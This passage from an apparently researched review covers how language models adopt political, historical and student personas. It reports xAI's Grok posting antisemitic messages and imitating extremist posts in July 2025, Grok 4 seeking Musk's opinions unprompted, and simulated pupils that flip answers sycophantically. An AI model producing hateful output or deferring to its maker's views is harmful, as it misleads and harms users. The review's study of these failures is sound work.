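Longer descriptions moved the larger models further from their defaults than shorter ones did, most clearly towards the ends of the economic axis. The extra detail made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The smallest models hardly followed either kind of prompt, even though they presumably know less about what a label such as "laissez-faire" implies and so had more to gain from an explanation. Gemma 3 1B answered on the persona's side 50 per cent of the time for every persona and both axes, exactly what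 it would score if it ignored the statements. For the same reason, its average position near the centre of the chart did not reflect moderate views.

The hardest persona for most models was the left-wing authoritarian. Models other than Gemma 3 1B gave left-wing answers to 74 per cent of the economic statements but authoritarian answers to only 48 per cent of the social ones, slightly worse than chance. Nearly all the models failed in this way, though they differed in which combinations were next hardest.

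The models were not refusing. When the researchers let them explain their answers in English, only 0.04 per cent of this persona's explanations for social answers contained the refusal phrases they searched for. In some explanations, the models used the persona's socialism to reach a libertarian answer. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity, and rejected "an eye for an eye" on the grounds that crime has social causes and offenders need rehabilitation.

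These answers may not be failures. The Political Compass Test counts belief in racial superiority as authoritarian, but a committed communist could reject that belief and still support one-party rule. Debevc and colleagues list the questionnaire's definitions, scarce examples in the training text and post-training as possible causes, but their test can't separate their effects. Support for a one-party state or for obedience to superiors would be a better measure of this persona than answers to the full set of social statements.

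Instructing Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist made its opinions milder without changing most of them. Without the persona, it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 61 per cent of the economic statements and gave left-wing answers to 71 per cent. As a centrist, it chose the "strongly" options for only 21 per cent but still gave left-wing answers to 64 per cent.

### What a forced questionnaire cannot show

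The models in these tests answered by choosing from a short list. Bernardelle and colleagues blocked every output except the four permitted options, so their models could not refuse, ask what a statement meant or agree with only part of it. A model that would decline to defend a racist statement in conversation still had to choose an option, and its choice counted toward the score like any other answer.

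In a small test by Bućan and colleagues, explicit permission to refuse made little difference to DeepSeek V3.1, which refused 5 of 420 questions (about 1.2 per cent). They did not repeat the test with the other six models, some of which may have been trained to be more cautious.

A neutral option also makes shifts in a model's answers harder to interpret. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max chose neutral for 81.6 per cent of questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did so for 6.4 per cent. When Qwen then plays a committed conservative, much of its apparent shift comes from taking a position on questions where it had previously chosen neutral. Giving up an opposing opinion is a different change, but it raises the same score.

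The order of the answer options can make a model appear to hold a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picks the first option would score 4.36 points on the authoritarian side of the Political Compass Test if that option is "strongly disagree". They rotated the options and answer keys so that such biases would cancel out. The test is also widely available online, so its statements may have been in a model's training data, possibly with typical answers.

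Letting a model write or reason at length before it chooses an answer may bring out more of its default political lean. Debevc and colleagues compared direct choices with choices that followed a written answer, and found average shifts of 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end, though these estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no real shift. When Qwen models reasoned at length first, the shifts grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. This evidence is weak because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the formats.

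A model may agree with a statement without being able to argue for it, answer objections or apply it to another task. Debevc and colleagues had the same political personas judge whether messages were hate speech. The assigned ideology and the wording of the persona each changed the average estimated probability of hate speech by 0.02 to 0.14. These effects were smaller than one might expect from personas that could move a model across most of the political chart.

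### Grok in July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI made the best-known attempt to shift the politics of a product available to millions of people, its chatbot Grok. Musk had accused Grok of repeating the views of established media. xAI could change Grok's answers through the system prompt, further training or the software that decides what Grok reads before it replies.

In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and afterwards published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders could follow later changes to the published prompts.

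On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, the company added two instructions to Grok's published prompt over that holiday weekend, one telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and the other telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. By 8 July, users were complaining of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, *Fortune*).

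These instructions tell the model which sources to distrust and which social rules it may break, and leave it to infer what sort of speaker would follow such advice. Unlike the personas in the controlled tests, they don't describe a conservative or list any opinions.

On 8 July, Grok posted a series of antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and referred to itself by a name that alluded to Hitler. xAI switched the bot off temporarily and removed the permission to make politically incorrect claims from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use.

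xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's input, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Many people blamed the new instruction instead. The update was active for 16 hours. The outdated instructions led Grok to imitate the posts it read on X, including extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault, and Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant" with users.

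The timing gives xAI's account some support, since the published instruction had been in place for a day or more before the worst posts appeared. The prompt for Grok 4, xAI's next model, also gives it some support, because it still allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. The permission was therefore probably not enough to cause the posts by itself, but it could have made them worse in combination with the outdated instructions. xAI also has an obvious interest in blaming a software update rather than a deliberate political change.

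If xAI's account is right, Grok took its manner from the posts it was answering, so the episode is also a poor example of a company giving a model a new ideology. Shanahan and colleagues describe something similar, in which a model continues a script in the voice that the text suggests.

### Why outsiders cannot isolate the prompt

To measure the effect of a prompt change, a tester would run the same model on the same questions with the old and new prompts, keeping everything else fixed. Outsiders can't be sure of doing this with Grok. The published prompt is only part of the bot's input, as xAI's account of hidden outdated instructions shows. The input also includes posts and search results, which change by the hour, and xAI can replace or retrain the model without announcing it. A tester could try both prompts on the version xAI sells to developers, but would have to trust xAI that it matched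 the bot on X.

This uncertainty affects the most useful outside measurement from that month. The New York Times put questions from a political survey to Grok and tracked its answers over time. According to FlowingData's summary, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

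The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes most of the change in those answers to short additions to the prompt. This is plausible because xAI can edit a prompt in minutes and the published edits fit the dates. But if so, the effect of prompting was imprecise, because an instruction meant to make Grok less "woke", Musk's term for its politics, moved a third of its answers in the opposite direction.

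A model can adopt its maker's opinions without being told to, so information about who made it can work like a persona prompt. When users asked Grok 4 for its view on a controversial topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said, although its system prompt did not tell it to. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but it identified xAI as its maker and looked for the company's or Musk's position. xAI then added a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

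Grok's shift probably came from something xAI did rather than from an industry-wide change. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports political quizzes given to seven chatbots, and only Grok's results changed notably. The quizzes don't show whether the cause was the prompt, the training or both.

### The Washington Post's test

A year later, the Washington Post asked several models more than two dozen political questions and let them answer in their own words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Researchers at Dartmouth College and Stanford University had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The Post recorded whether each answer presented left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

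The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 per cent. (The Post disclosed in the article that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.) Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets as conservative, also leaned left more often than right.

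Grok 4.3 was much more evenly divided. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that the model gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 per cent of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 33 per cent and both in 27 per cent. With roughly thirty questions, the seven-point gap between left and right is about two answers, so a slightly different set of questions could have reversed it. The difference between Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 is much larger and more reliable.

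The division no longer followed the pattern of July 2025, when Grok's answers on social issues had moved left. In the Post's test, one of its right-leaning answers was about transgender rights. The Post's count does not measure accuracy. An answer can give only one side's arguments because the model is biased or because the evidence favours that side.

Bućan and colleagues had tested the same version of Grok a month earlier with multiple-choice questions. Without a persona, it scored slightly right of centre on economics, the only one of their seven models to do so, and slightly progressive on social questions. Two very different methods put Grok 4.3 near the middle.

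Yet explicit persona prompts moved that same version by an average of 28.8 points, and it was one of the four models that could reach all the combinations of economics and liberty. Its mixed default answers therefore can't come from an inability to speak as a conservative. It is harder for a company to make a model's default more conservative than for a user to get a conservative character, because the default also has to stay accurate and acceptable on every other subject. xAI's short instructions in 2025 also never specified exactly which views Grok should hold.

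## Writers from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries

Researchers can score a political persona with a questionnaire, but they have to judge a historical persona against surviving texts from its period, because nobody alive today writes the way people did in 1913. A historical persona can fail through anachronism, by using a fact, phrase or attitude from after its time. Even without anachronisms, it can be pastiche, an imitation that readers recognise because it exaggerates the original.

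In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914. In the system prompt, they stated the book's date and told the model to continue the passage in the same style for at least 200 words. One passage, about early cinema, ended by introducing the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and recommended it for wildlife and candid shots, which sounds more like a modern camera magazine than a book from that period.

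### Dating the model's prose

To estimate how old the continuations sounded, the researchers trained a small language model to predict a passage's publication date, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. They then compared the distribution of predicted dates for real passages (P) with the distribution for a model's continuations (Q). Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is based on how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

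JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x))

It is zero when the distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap at all. For a sense of scale, suppose every real passage gets a date in the 1910s, while the model's passages are split evenly between the 1910s and the 2000s. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.31. (The paper does not give its base, so this is only a rough guide.)

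GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example of period prose and 0.350 with twenty (lower is better), so extra examples did not help. Its predicted dates peaked in the twenty-first century. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006, but its continuations were less coherent than GPT-4o's.

Fine-tuning also worked on this measure. After training on about two thousand passages and their real continuations, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002. This score doesn't show that it imitates better than GPT-1914, because the judge was trained only to predict dates and could probably do so from fairly crude features of style.

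### What experts could still detect

For a harder test, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One encyclopedia entry placed Alsace in Germany, another passage attributed beriberi to a fungus, and a third described a colourful sunrise on the moon. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the question-and-answer pairs, and kept the rest for testing.

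Three experts judged 80 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-4o and 48 per cent for ordinary GPT-4o-mini. They found the task difficult and often had to look things up. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.554), partly because they had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound.

Another group of experts took what the researchers call an intruder test, in which they saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, three from models and one from a real book, and had to pick the real one. They picked the real answer 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's 4 per cent. Random guessing would have picked each about 25 per cent of the time.

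The fine-tuned model fooled experts fairly often, but they still preferred the genuine passage by a wide margin. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation might require a model pretrained on period prose. They tested only simple prompts, on models that are now more than two years old.

### A larger test with newer models

Much of that pessimism about prompting is now out of date. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. Each question comes with a description of its context, such as a religious periodical published in New York in 1903.

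Of the questions, 359 ask for missing text and 273 are generation questions, which ask for a new passage or a line of dialogue. The other 234 test knowledge and inference, and some of these have no answer in their period. For example, a model asked about ferrite rod antennas from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook should say that it lacks the information, because these antennas did not exist until the 1940s.

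For 520 of the simpler questions, a model judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) compares an answer with the genuine one without knowing which is which, and passes it if it is at least as good. The remaining 346, including all the generation questions, get partial credit in four steps:

1. The judge, here Claude Sonnet 5, compares every pair of reference answers, which include genuine passages and distractors. Some distractors come from other books and others from language models.
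2. A Bradley-Terry model, similar to a chess rating system, gives each reference answer a strength θ. The probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB)).
3. The judge compares the new answer with every reference answer, twice each with the order reversed, to estimate its strength.
4. A formula converts the gap between that strength and the genuine answers' average into a score. The researchers set the formula so that an average genuine answer scores 90, which makes 90 the practical ceiling.

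One question was how a US Army engineer in 1861 would have argued for large smooth-bore guns over the newer rifled ones. GPT-4o suggested that both would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer beat two weak distractors but lost to one by Gemini 3.6 Flash and another by Claude Opus 5, and scored about 16 out of 100. The score was probably low because the answer implied too much certainty that rifled guns would win, which an engineer in 1861 could not have known.

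Six human readers also ranked 90 pairs of answers. They agreed with the automatic ranking about as often (68.9 per cent of the time) as they agreed with one another (66.7 per cent). A difference between two models' generation scores has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant.

| Model | Missing text | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
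| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| Talkie, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

The generation score rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 through better models and prompting alone. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, effectively the same as GPT-5.6, and neither is significantly ahead of GPT-5.4. It is not yet clear whether progress has stalled or the latest models differ by less than the benchmark can detect. The benchmark excludes Anthropic's models because Claude is the judge.

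Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the high scores. The researchers avoided famous books, and when they asked four models to fill in obscure names from 16 of the texts, the models failed all 240 times.

### Why an answer can have the right date and the wrong voice

A date fidelity of 99.3 does not mean that 99.3 per cent of Astra's answers sound like the right year. The researchers trained a new classifier on 66,000 dated passages and recorded how far its prediction for each answer fell from the requested date. They then ranked that error among the classifier's errors on genuine passages of similar date and length. If a model's answers were indistinguishable from the real thing, these rankings would be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The score is

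100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

where W is the distance of the model's rankings from an even spread, and W₀ is the average distance for genuine passages. Astra's 99.3 therefore means that the classifier made almost the same pattern of errors on its answers as on real texts. On average it dated Astra's answers 4 years too late, compared with 79 years for GPT-4o.

Subtle differences can reveal that an answer is modern. An 1888 medical textbook calls the contraction of the heart "the real cause" of blood flow, while a present-day model called it the "primary driver". "Primary driver" was rare before 1960, and it allows for other causes, which the textbook's phrase does not.

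The human authenticity score comes from another classifier, which was trained to distinguish genuine period passages from language models' imitations. Underwood and colleagues use the same kind of comparison with genuine text, so Astra's 23.7 means that the classifier still rated its answers as very different from authentic ones. It is not the share of answers that would fool a reader. The researchers advise giving this score little weight because fine-tuning can raise it fairly easily.

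Astra's answers also have faults that readers can see. Its versions of characters from nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where the real characters would not, and the women become exaggeratedly pious. Critics call such fake antique English "Wardour Street", after a London street once known for imitation old furniture.

A date classifier can miss this sort of caricature because it estimates when people wrote in a style, not whether a particular speaker would have used it. "Thou" appears in many Victorian hymns and poems, so the classifier may still place a novel's heroine in the right decade when she says it to her brother. Xiao and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in survey personas.

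Text can also read as pastiche because of what it leaves out. In an informal test, the researchers showed Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves and asked which two came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. A language model had written one of the others, which described a sleeve that widened towards the elbow and gave "a light and graceful effect". None of its words were too modern, but Opus 5 rejected it because it named no fabric or type of sleeve, whereas a real fashion column told readers what to ask for.

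### The wrong context and the fine-tuned model

Underwood and colleagues shuffled the descriptions of context to check whether models used them. GPT-5.4 received the correct questions but was in effect told to answer as the wrong kind of writer. Its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its scores on missing text and knowledge fell by 6 to 7 points.

The prompt clearly steered the model towards a particular writer rather than a vaguely old-fashioned voice. But GPT-5.4 with the wrong context scored twice as high as GPT-4o with the right one, so part of the score must come from general ability and from clues in the questions. For example, a model can tell a good deal about the period from a question about new 15-inch smooth-bore guns, whatever description it is given.

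Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from other period books greatly improved its style. Its date fidelity rose from 65.8 to 98.9, and its human authenticity rose from 11.9 to 88.4, the highest of any model in the test. Its generation score rose from 44.0 to 53.8, just short of a significant improvement, but its score for missing text fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

The researchers don't establish why it became so much worse at filling gaps. The training may have rewarded prose that sounded right even when it didn't follow from the surrounding text. Prompting a newer model produced much better answers than fine-tuning an older one, although the newer models still have a recognisable machine style.

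### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers train a new model without modern text instead of asking a modern model to ignore what it has learned. The largest such model in these studies is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

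Talkie's results on Chronologic are mixed. The conversational version scored 32.9 on generation, above GPT-4o and above every other model with public weights except Kimi K3. It did badly at filling in missing text (6.3) and answering knowledge questions (22.6). Its date fidelity was good (87.7) but lower than GPT-5.4's or GPT-6 Astra's. Its answers sounded about 13 years too late on average, and Underwood and colleagues suggest this is because its training text probably contains more books from the later decades.

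A 1930 training cutoff doesn't make Talkie answer consistently as if the year were 1930. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports that he asked 100 copies of Talkie what year it was and got a median answer of about 1860. One answer named James Buchanan as the current president and Lincoln as his likely successor. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports Duvenaud as saying that Talkie can't work out its own cutoff date. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) objects to the project's slogan, "an LM from 1930", because it suggests that the user is talking to someone from the past.

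No chatbot conversations existed in 1930, so Levine and colleagues first taught Talkie to converse by training it on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and similar books. Breen thinks the etiquette manuals explain why the conversational version sounds more like late Victorian parlour conversation than speech from the 1920s. Levine and colleagues then used Claude to rate Talkie's answers and to hold conversations with it for further training. They admit that this reintroduced some modern influence, and an earlier version of Talkie wrote in lists after the process.

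Talkie also learned some facts about the Second World War and the division of Germany, because the filters missed some modern text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained another model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913 and found that it could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a series of volumes that began before 1913. The library record gave the date of the first volume, so the later ones passed the filter.

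Such leaks appear to be rare. Luo and colleagues asked several of these models about 1,744 historical events and counted any real knowledge of an event after a model's cutoff as leakage. The rate was at most 0.9 per cent. But the models also knew little about events before their cutoffs. Talkie correctly dated and explained 34.5 per cent of them and TypewriterLM 6.2 per cent. A model with poor recall could have been trained on more modern text than this test can detect.

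### Why likelihood scores favour Talkie

The same benchmark can make Talkie look like one of the best models or one of the worst, depending on how the researchers use it. So far the scores have come from free answers. For models with public weights, Underwood and colleagues also calculated the probability that each model assigned to the genuine answer and to the distractors, then checked whether the genuine answer came out highest. These are the percentages of questions on which it did:

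| Model | Missing text | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Same design, trained on web text | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Talkie led in every column. The second model has the same design as Talkie, so the large gap between them comes from their training text.

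This method gives a model credit for assigning a higher probability to a passage of genuine period prose than to the alternatives, which training on period prose leads it to do. The model never has to write anything. A model trained on the web often assigns a higher probability to a distractor with modern wording, even if the content is wrong, and can therefore score below chance. Luo and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the prose of the 1800s. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2 to 40.0.

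A model that answers freely has to follow a modern instruction, keep track of several constraints and compose a coherent passage. Large assistants are good at this and can also reason at length before they write. Talkie's base model scored 39.5 on missing text by likelihood but only 1.5 when it had to write the answer itself. The two tables also contain mostly different models, because meaningful probabilities are hard to get from closed commercial models and from models that reason first, and how GPT-6 Astra would do on likelihood is unknown.

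The methods suit different uses. A student who wants to question a simulated Victorian needs one good answer, while a historian might prefer to measure how probable a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book was in different decades, countries or genres. That requires a model whose probabilities match the period's writing, and Underwood and colleagues say that no model they tested is reliable enough yet.

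### Period pretraining or better prompting

The argument for period pretraining is that a model can't reveal what it never learned. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which introduces a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, compares models prompted to play Victorians to costume drama, where characters in period dress have present-day assumptions. Breen makes a similar point about chatbots told to act like Lincoln.

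Tests that prompt a model to answer as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date support part of this argument. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, found that such prompts succeeded about 82.5 per cent of the time when a question was directly about a later fact, but only 19.2 per cent of the time when the later fact merely affected the answer. For instance, a model given a 2018 cutoff should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened.

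Models trained to reason did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 per cent and OpenAI's o3 on 48 to 53 per cent, compared with 14 to 20 per cent for GPT-4o. But reasoning doesn't always help. On a different selection of indirect questions in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o scored 50.5 per cent, but only 25.1 per cent when told to think step by step, perhaps because it recalled later events as it reasoned. Asking it to restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates raised the score to 66.4 per cent.

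Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also argue in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that a period persona prompt can't reliably keep out later knowledge. They had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral than people today. But GPT-5.5 took part as a modern AI, not as a persona from 1930, so the experiment doesn't show that Talkie works better than a prompted persona.

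Underwood and colleagues now think that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that review their own writing, rather than from models trained without knowledge of the present. They base this on evidence that reasoning models judge writing better than they produce it. When asked to choose between one of its own low-scoring answers and the genuine passage, a model chose the genuine passage 71 to 84 per cent of the time.

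This is encouraging, but a model answering a user has no genuine passage to compare with its draft. The researchers don't report testing whether a model scores higher when it criticises and rewrites its answer. Reasoning can't explain all of the improvement since 2024, because GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, already scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o.

A prompted frontier model is now clearly the better choice for a conversation with a historical character, with a generation score of about 71 against Talkie's 33. Whether the prompted model represents the outdated beliefs it expresses as true is a separate question. Period pretraining is more promising for measuring what was probable in a period's writing or limiting the model's access to later events. Talkie's advantage over the web-trained model of the same design suggests that larger period models would be worth having, but the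 supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model roughly as capable as the original ChatGPT.

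## Students who do not know the answer

A simulated pupil should lack knowledge that most adults have, just as a Victorian persona should lack knowledge that nobody had in its time. Trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils, and developers use them to test automated tutors. Both groups need a pupil that makes a real child's mistakes and keeps making them until somebody gives it a reason to stop. The idea goes back at least to *Novice Learner and Expert Tutor*, a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

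### Why ignorance is hard to prompt

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only make the model less likely to use what it learned about subtraction. The prompt also usually has to name the method that the simulated pupil doesn't know.

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines simulated pupils that teachers had used for practice. The profile of one, a third-grader named Raphael, states that he does not understand "regrouping or borrowing" in subtraction and does not know how to check his answer by adding. The model therefore reads the names of the correct methods before it writes Raphael's first reply. This could make mistakes more likely, though Xu and colleagues did not test it.

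The profile also gives Raphael a method for subtracting, which is probably more useful because it specifies what the model should write. In each column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, so he gets 351 for 325 − 74 instead of the correct 251. The simulated Raphael still sometimes subtracted correctly. When a teacher asked how many apples would remain if she took 30 from 325, he said 295, although his method gives 315.

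*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "competence paradox" for the problem that a model good enough to talk like a child has also learned the child's schoolwork. The paper is theoretical and proposes specifying exactly what the simulated student knows.

### A pupil who adds fractions wrongly

Suppose a pupil adds fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators, and so gets 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 instead of 5/6. If a tutor asks this pupil for 1/4 + 2/3, a faithful answer is 3/7, perhaps with the explanation "I added the tops and then the bottoms". An answer of 11/12 is competence leakage, because the pupil's method cannot produce it.

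There is also a leak if the pupil answers 3/7 but adds that he probably should have found a common denominator. Xu and colleagues call this metacognition leakage, meaning that the pupil notices a mistake he should not be able to see, or learns from the conversation when his profile says he shouldn't. They call the first kind of leak knowledge leakage.

A tutor's hint makes the pupil harder for a model to play. Suppose the pupil says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and the tutor replies, "You started with a half and added something. Is 2/5 more than a half?" It isn't, so a faithfully played pupil might start to doubt his method, but he still wouldn't know what to do instead. If he answers that 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6, the model has used knowledge the pupil lacks. If the tutor only reminds him to simplify his answer, he has no reason to change 2/5, which is already in its lowest terms.

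Xu and colleagues classified simulated pupils' departures from their profiles in 130 practice conversations, and knowledge leakage was the largest category. It made up 66.9 per cent of the departures from Raphael's profile, 55.4 per cent of those in a science lesson and 36.5 per cent of those in a first-grade addition lesson. Metacognition leakage made up between 7.7 and 12.4 per cent. The researchers chose only conversations with at least one departure, so these figures don't measure how often simulated pupils leak.

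The researchers then asked several models the questions that had caused leaks in the subtraction and science lessons. GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played both pupils, broke Raphael's profile 61.7 per cent of the time when given the question alone and 88.3 per cent when also given the original conversation. Selection may explain part of that increase, because the same model had already failed in these conversations. When the model generated the pupil's side of the conversation afresh, the rate was 70.0 per cent, so the effect of the conversation is probably smaller than the first comparison suggests.

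### Feedback that misses the misconception

In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether a language model keeps simulating a misconception after feedback unrelated to it. They used about a thousand problems from each of two collections, Malrule and Eedi. Malrule pairs arithmetic problems with known patterns of error. Eedi contains real multiple-choice questions, with expert labels for the misconceptions behind the wrong options.

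The prompt told the model that it was a student learning maths, gave it a problem and a wrong answer, and said that it believed the answer was correct. It then received one of three kinds of feedback:

- Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer.
- Misaligned feedback addressed a different but plausible misconception.
- Generic feedback said, "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

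The researchers counted how often the model changed to the correct answer, which they call a flip. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the flip rates under targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, their selective flip score is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

A pupil who corrects himself only after relevant feedback scores 1, and one who pays no attention to what the feedback says scores 0. These are the results on Malrule:

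| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, standard | 95% | 94% | 93% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The Eedi results were similar, with scores between 0.00 and 0.11. An extra instruction to consider whether the feedback fitted the pupil's own approach raised the best score on either collection only to 0.14, mainly because the models flipped less often after generic feedback. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models that scored 0.14, still flipped 91 per cent of the time after targeted feedback and 89 per cent after misaligned feedback.

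The models appear to have solved the problems again themselves. In one problem, the pupil had answered 13 when asked to solve |x + 1| = −14. The targeted hint was that an absolute value can't be negative, and the misaligned hint was only that the bars enclose the whole expression. After either hint, the reasoning version of Qwen3 80B "remembered" that absolute values can't be negative and concluded that there was no solution.

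Although Do and colleagues call this sycophantic, few replies merely agreed with the teacher. Most explained the correction in a way that sounded connected to the feedback, which makes the failure hard to notice in a single conversation. Asking the model to explain its wrong answer first did not help either. The stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, then dropped them when they received the feedback.

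One weakness of the test is that the prompt gave the model the wrong answer without the misconception behind it. The model had to work out why a pupil might write 2/5, and without a clear idea of the cause it could hardly tell relevant feedback from irrelevant. The researchers also had no flip rates from real children, who sometimes correct themselves when a teacher merely looks doubtful. Still, few teachers would expect more than 90 per cent of pupils with a settled misconception to find the right answer after hearing only that theirs was wrong.

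The missing misconception may also explain why this study and the one by Xu and colleagues had different results for stronger models. Do and colleagues found that models which could solve more problems unaided were less selective, though this is partly built into the score, which subtracts the flip rate after generic feedback. Xu and colleagues, whose profiles spelled out the pupil's faulty method, found that more capable models generally broke their profiles less often. A capable model may be better at following a faulty method while being no better at inventing one. Extra reasoning did not solve the problem in either study. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 broke its profile somewhat more often in conversation than with none.

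Fine-tuning helped much more than prompting. Do and colleagues trained two small models on replies in which the pupil changed its answer only in response to the relevant hint. Qwen3 4B's score rose by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose by 0.447 and 0.090. GPT-4o-mini wrote the sample replies, so the models learned the researchers' idea of a stubborn pupil, which may differ from how real pupils behave.

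### What accuracy misses

Checking the pupil's first answer would not have revealed any of this, because the prompt supplied the intended wrong answer and every simulated pupil in that test began with it.

Average scores can also mislead. If a class gets 60 per cent of its fraction problems right, a model that makes random slips on 40 per cent of them will match the class's average score. But a real pupil who adds denominators will get nearly every sum with unlike fractions wrong and may do well on everything else. A tutor who practised on the model would not learn to spot that pattern. A useful test therefore has to check which questions the simulated pupil gets wrong, what the mistake is, and whether the pupil repeats it after an irrelevant hint.

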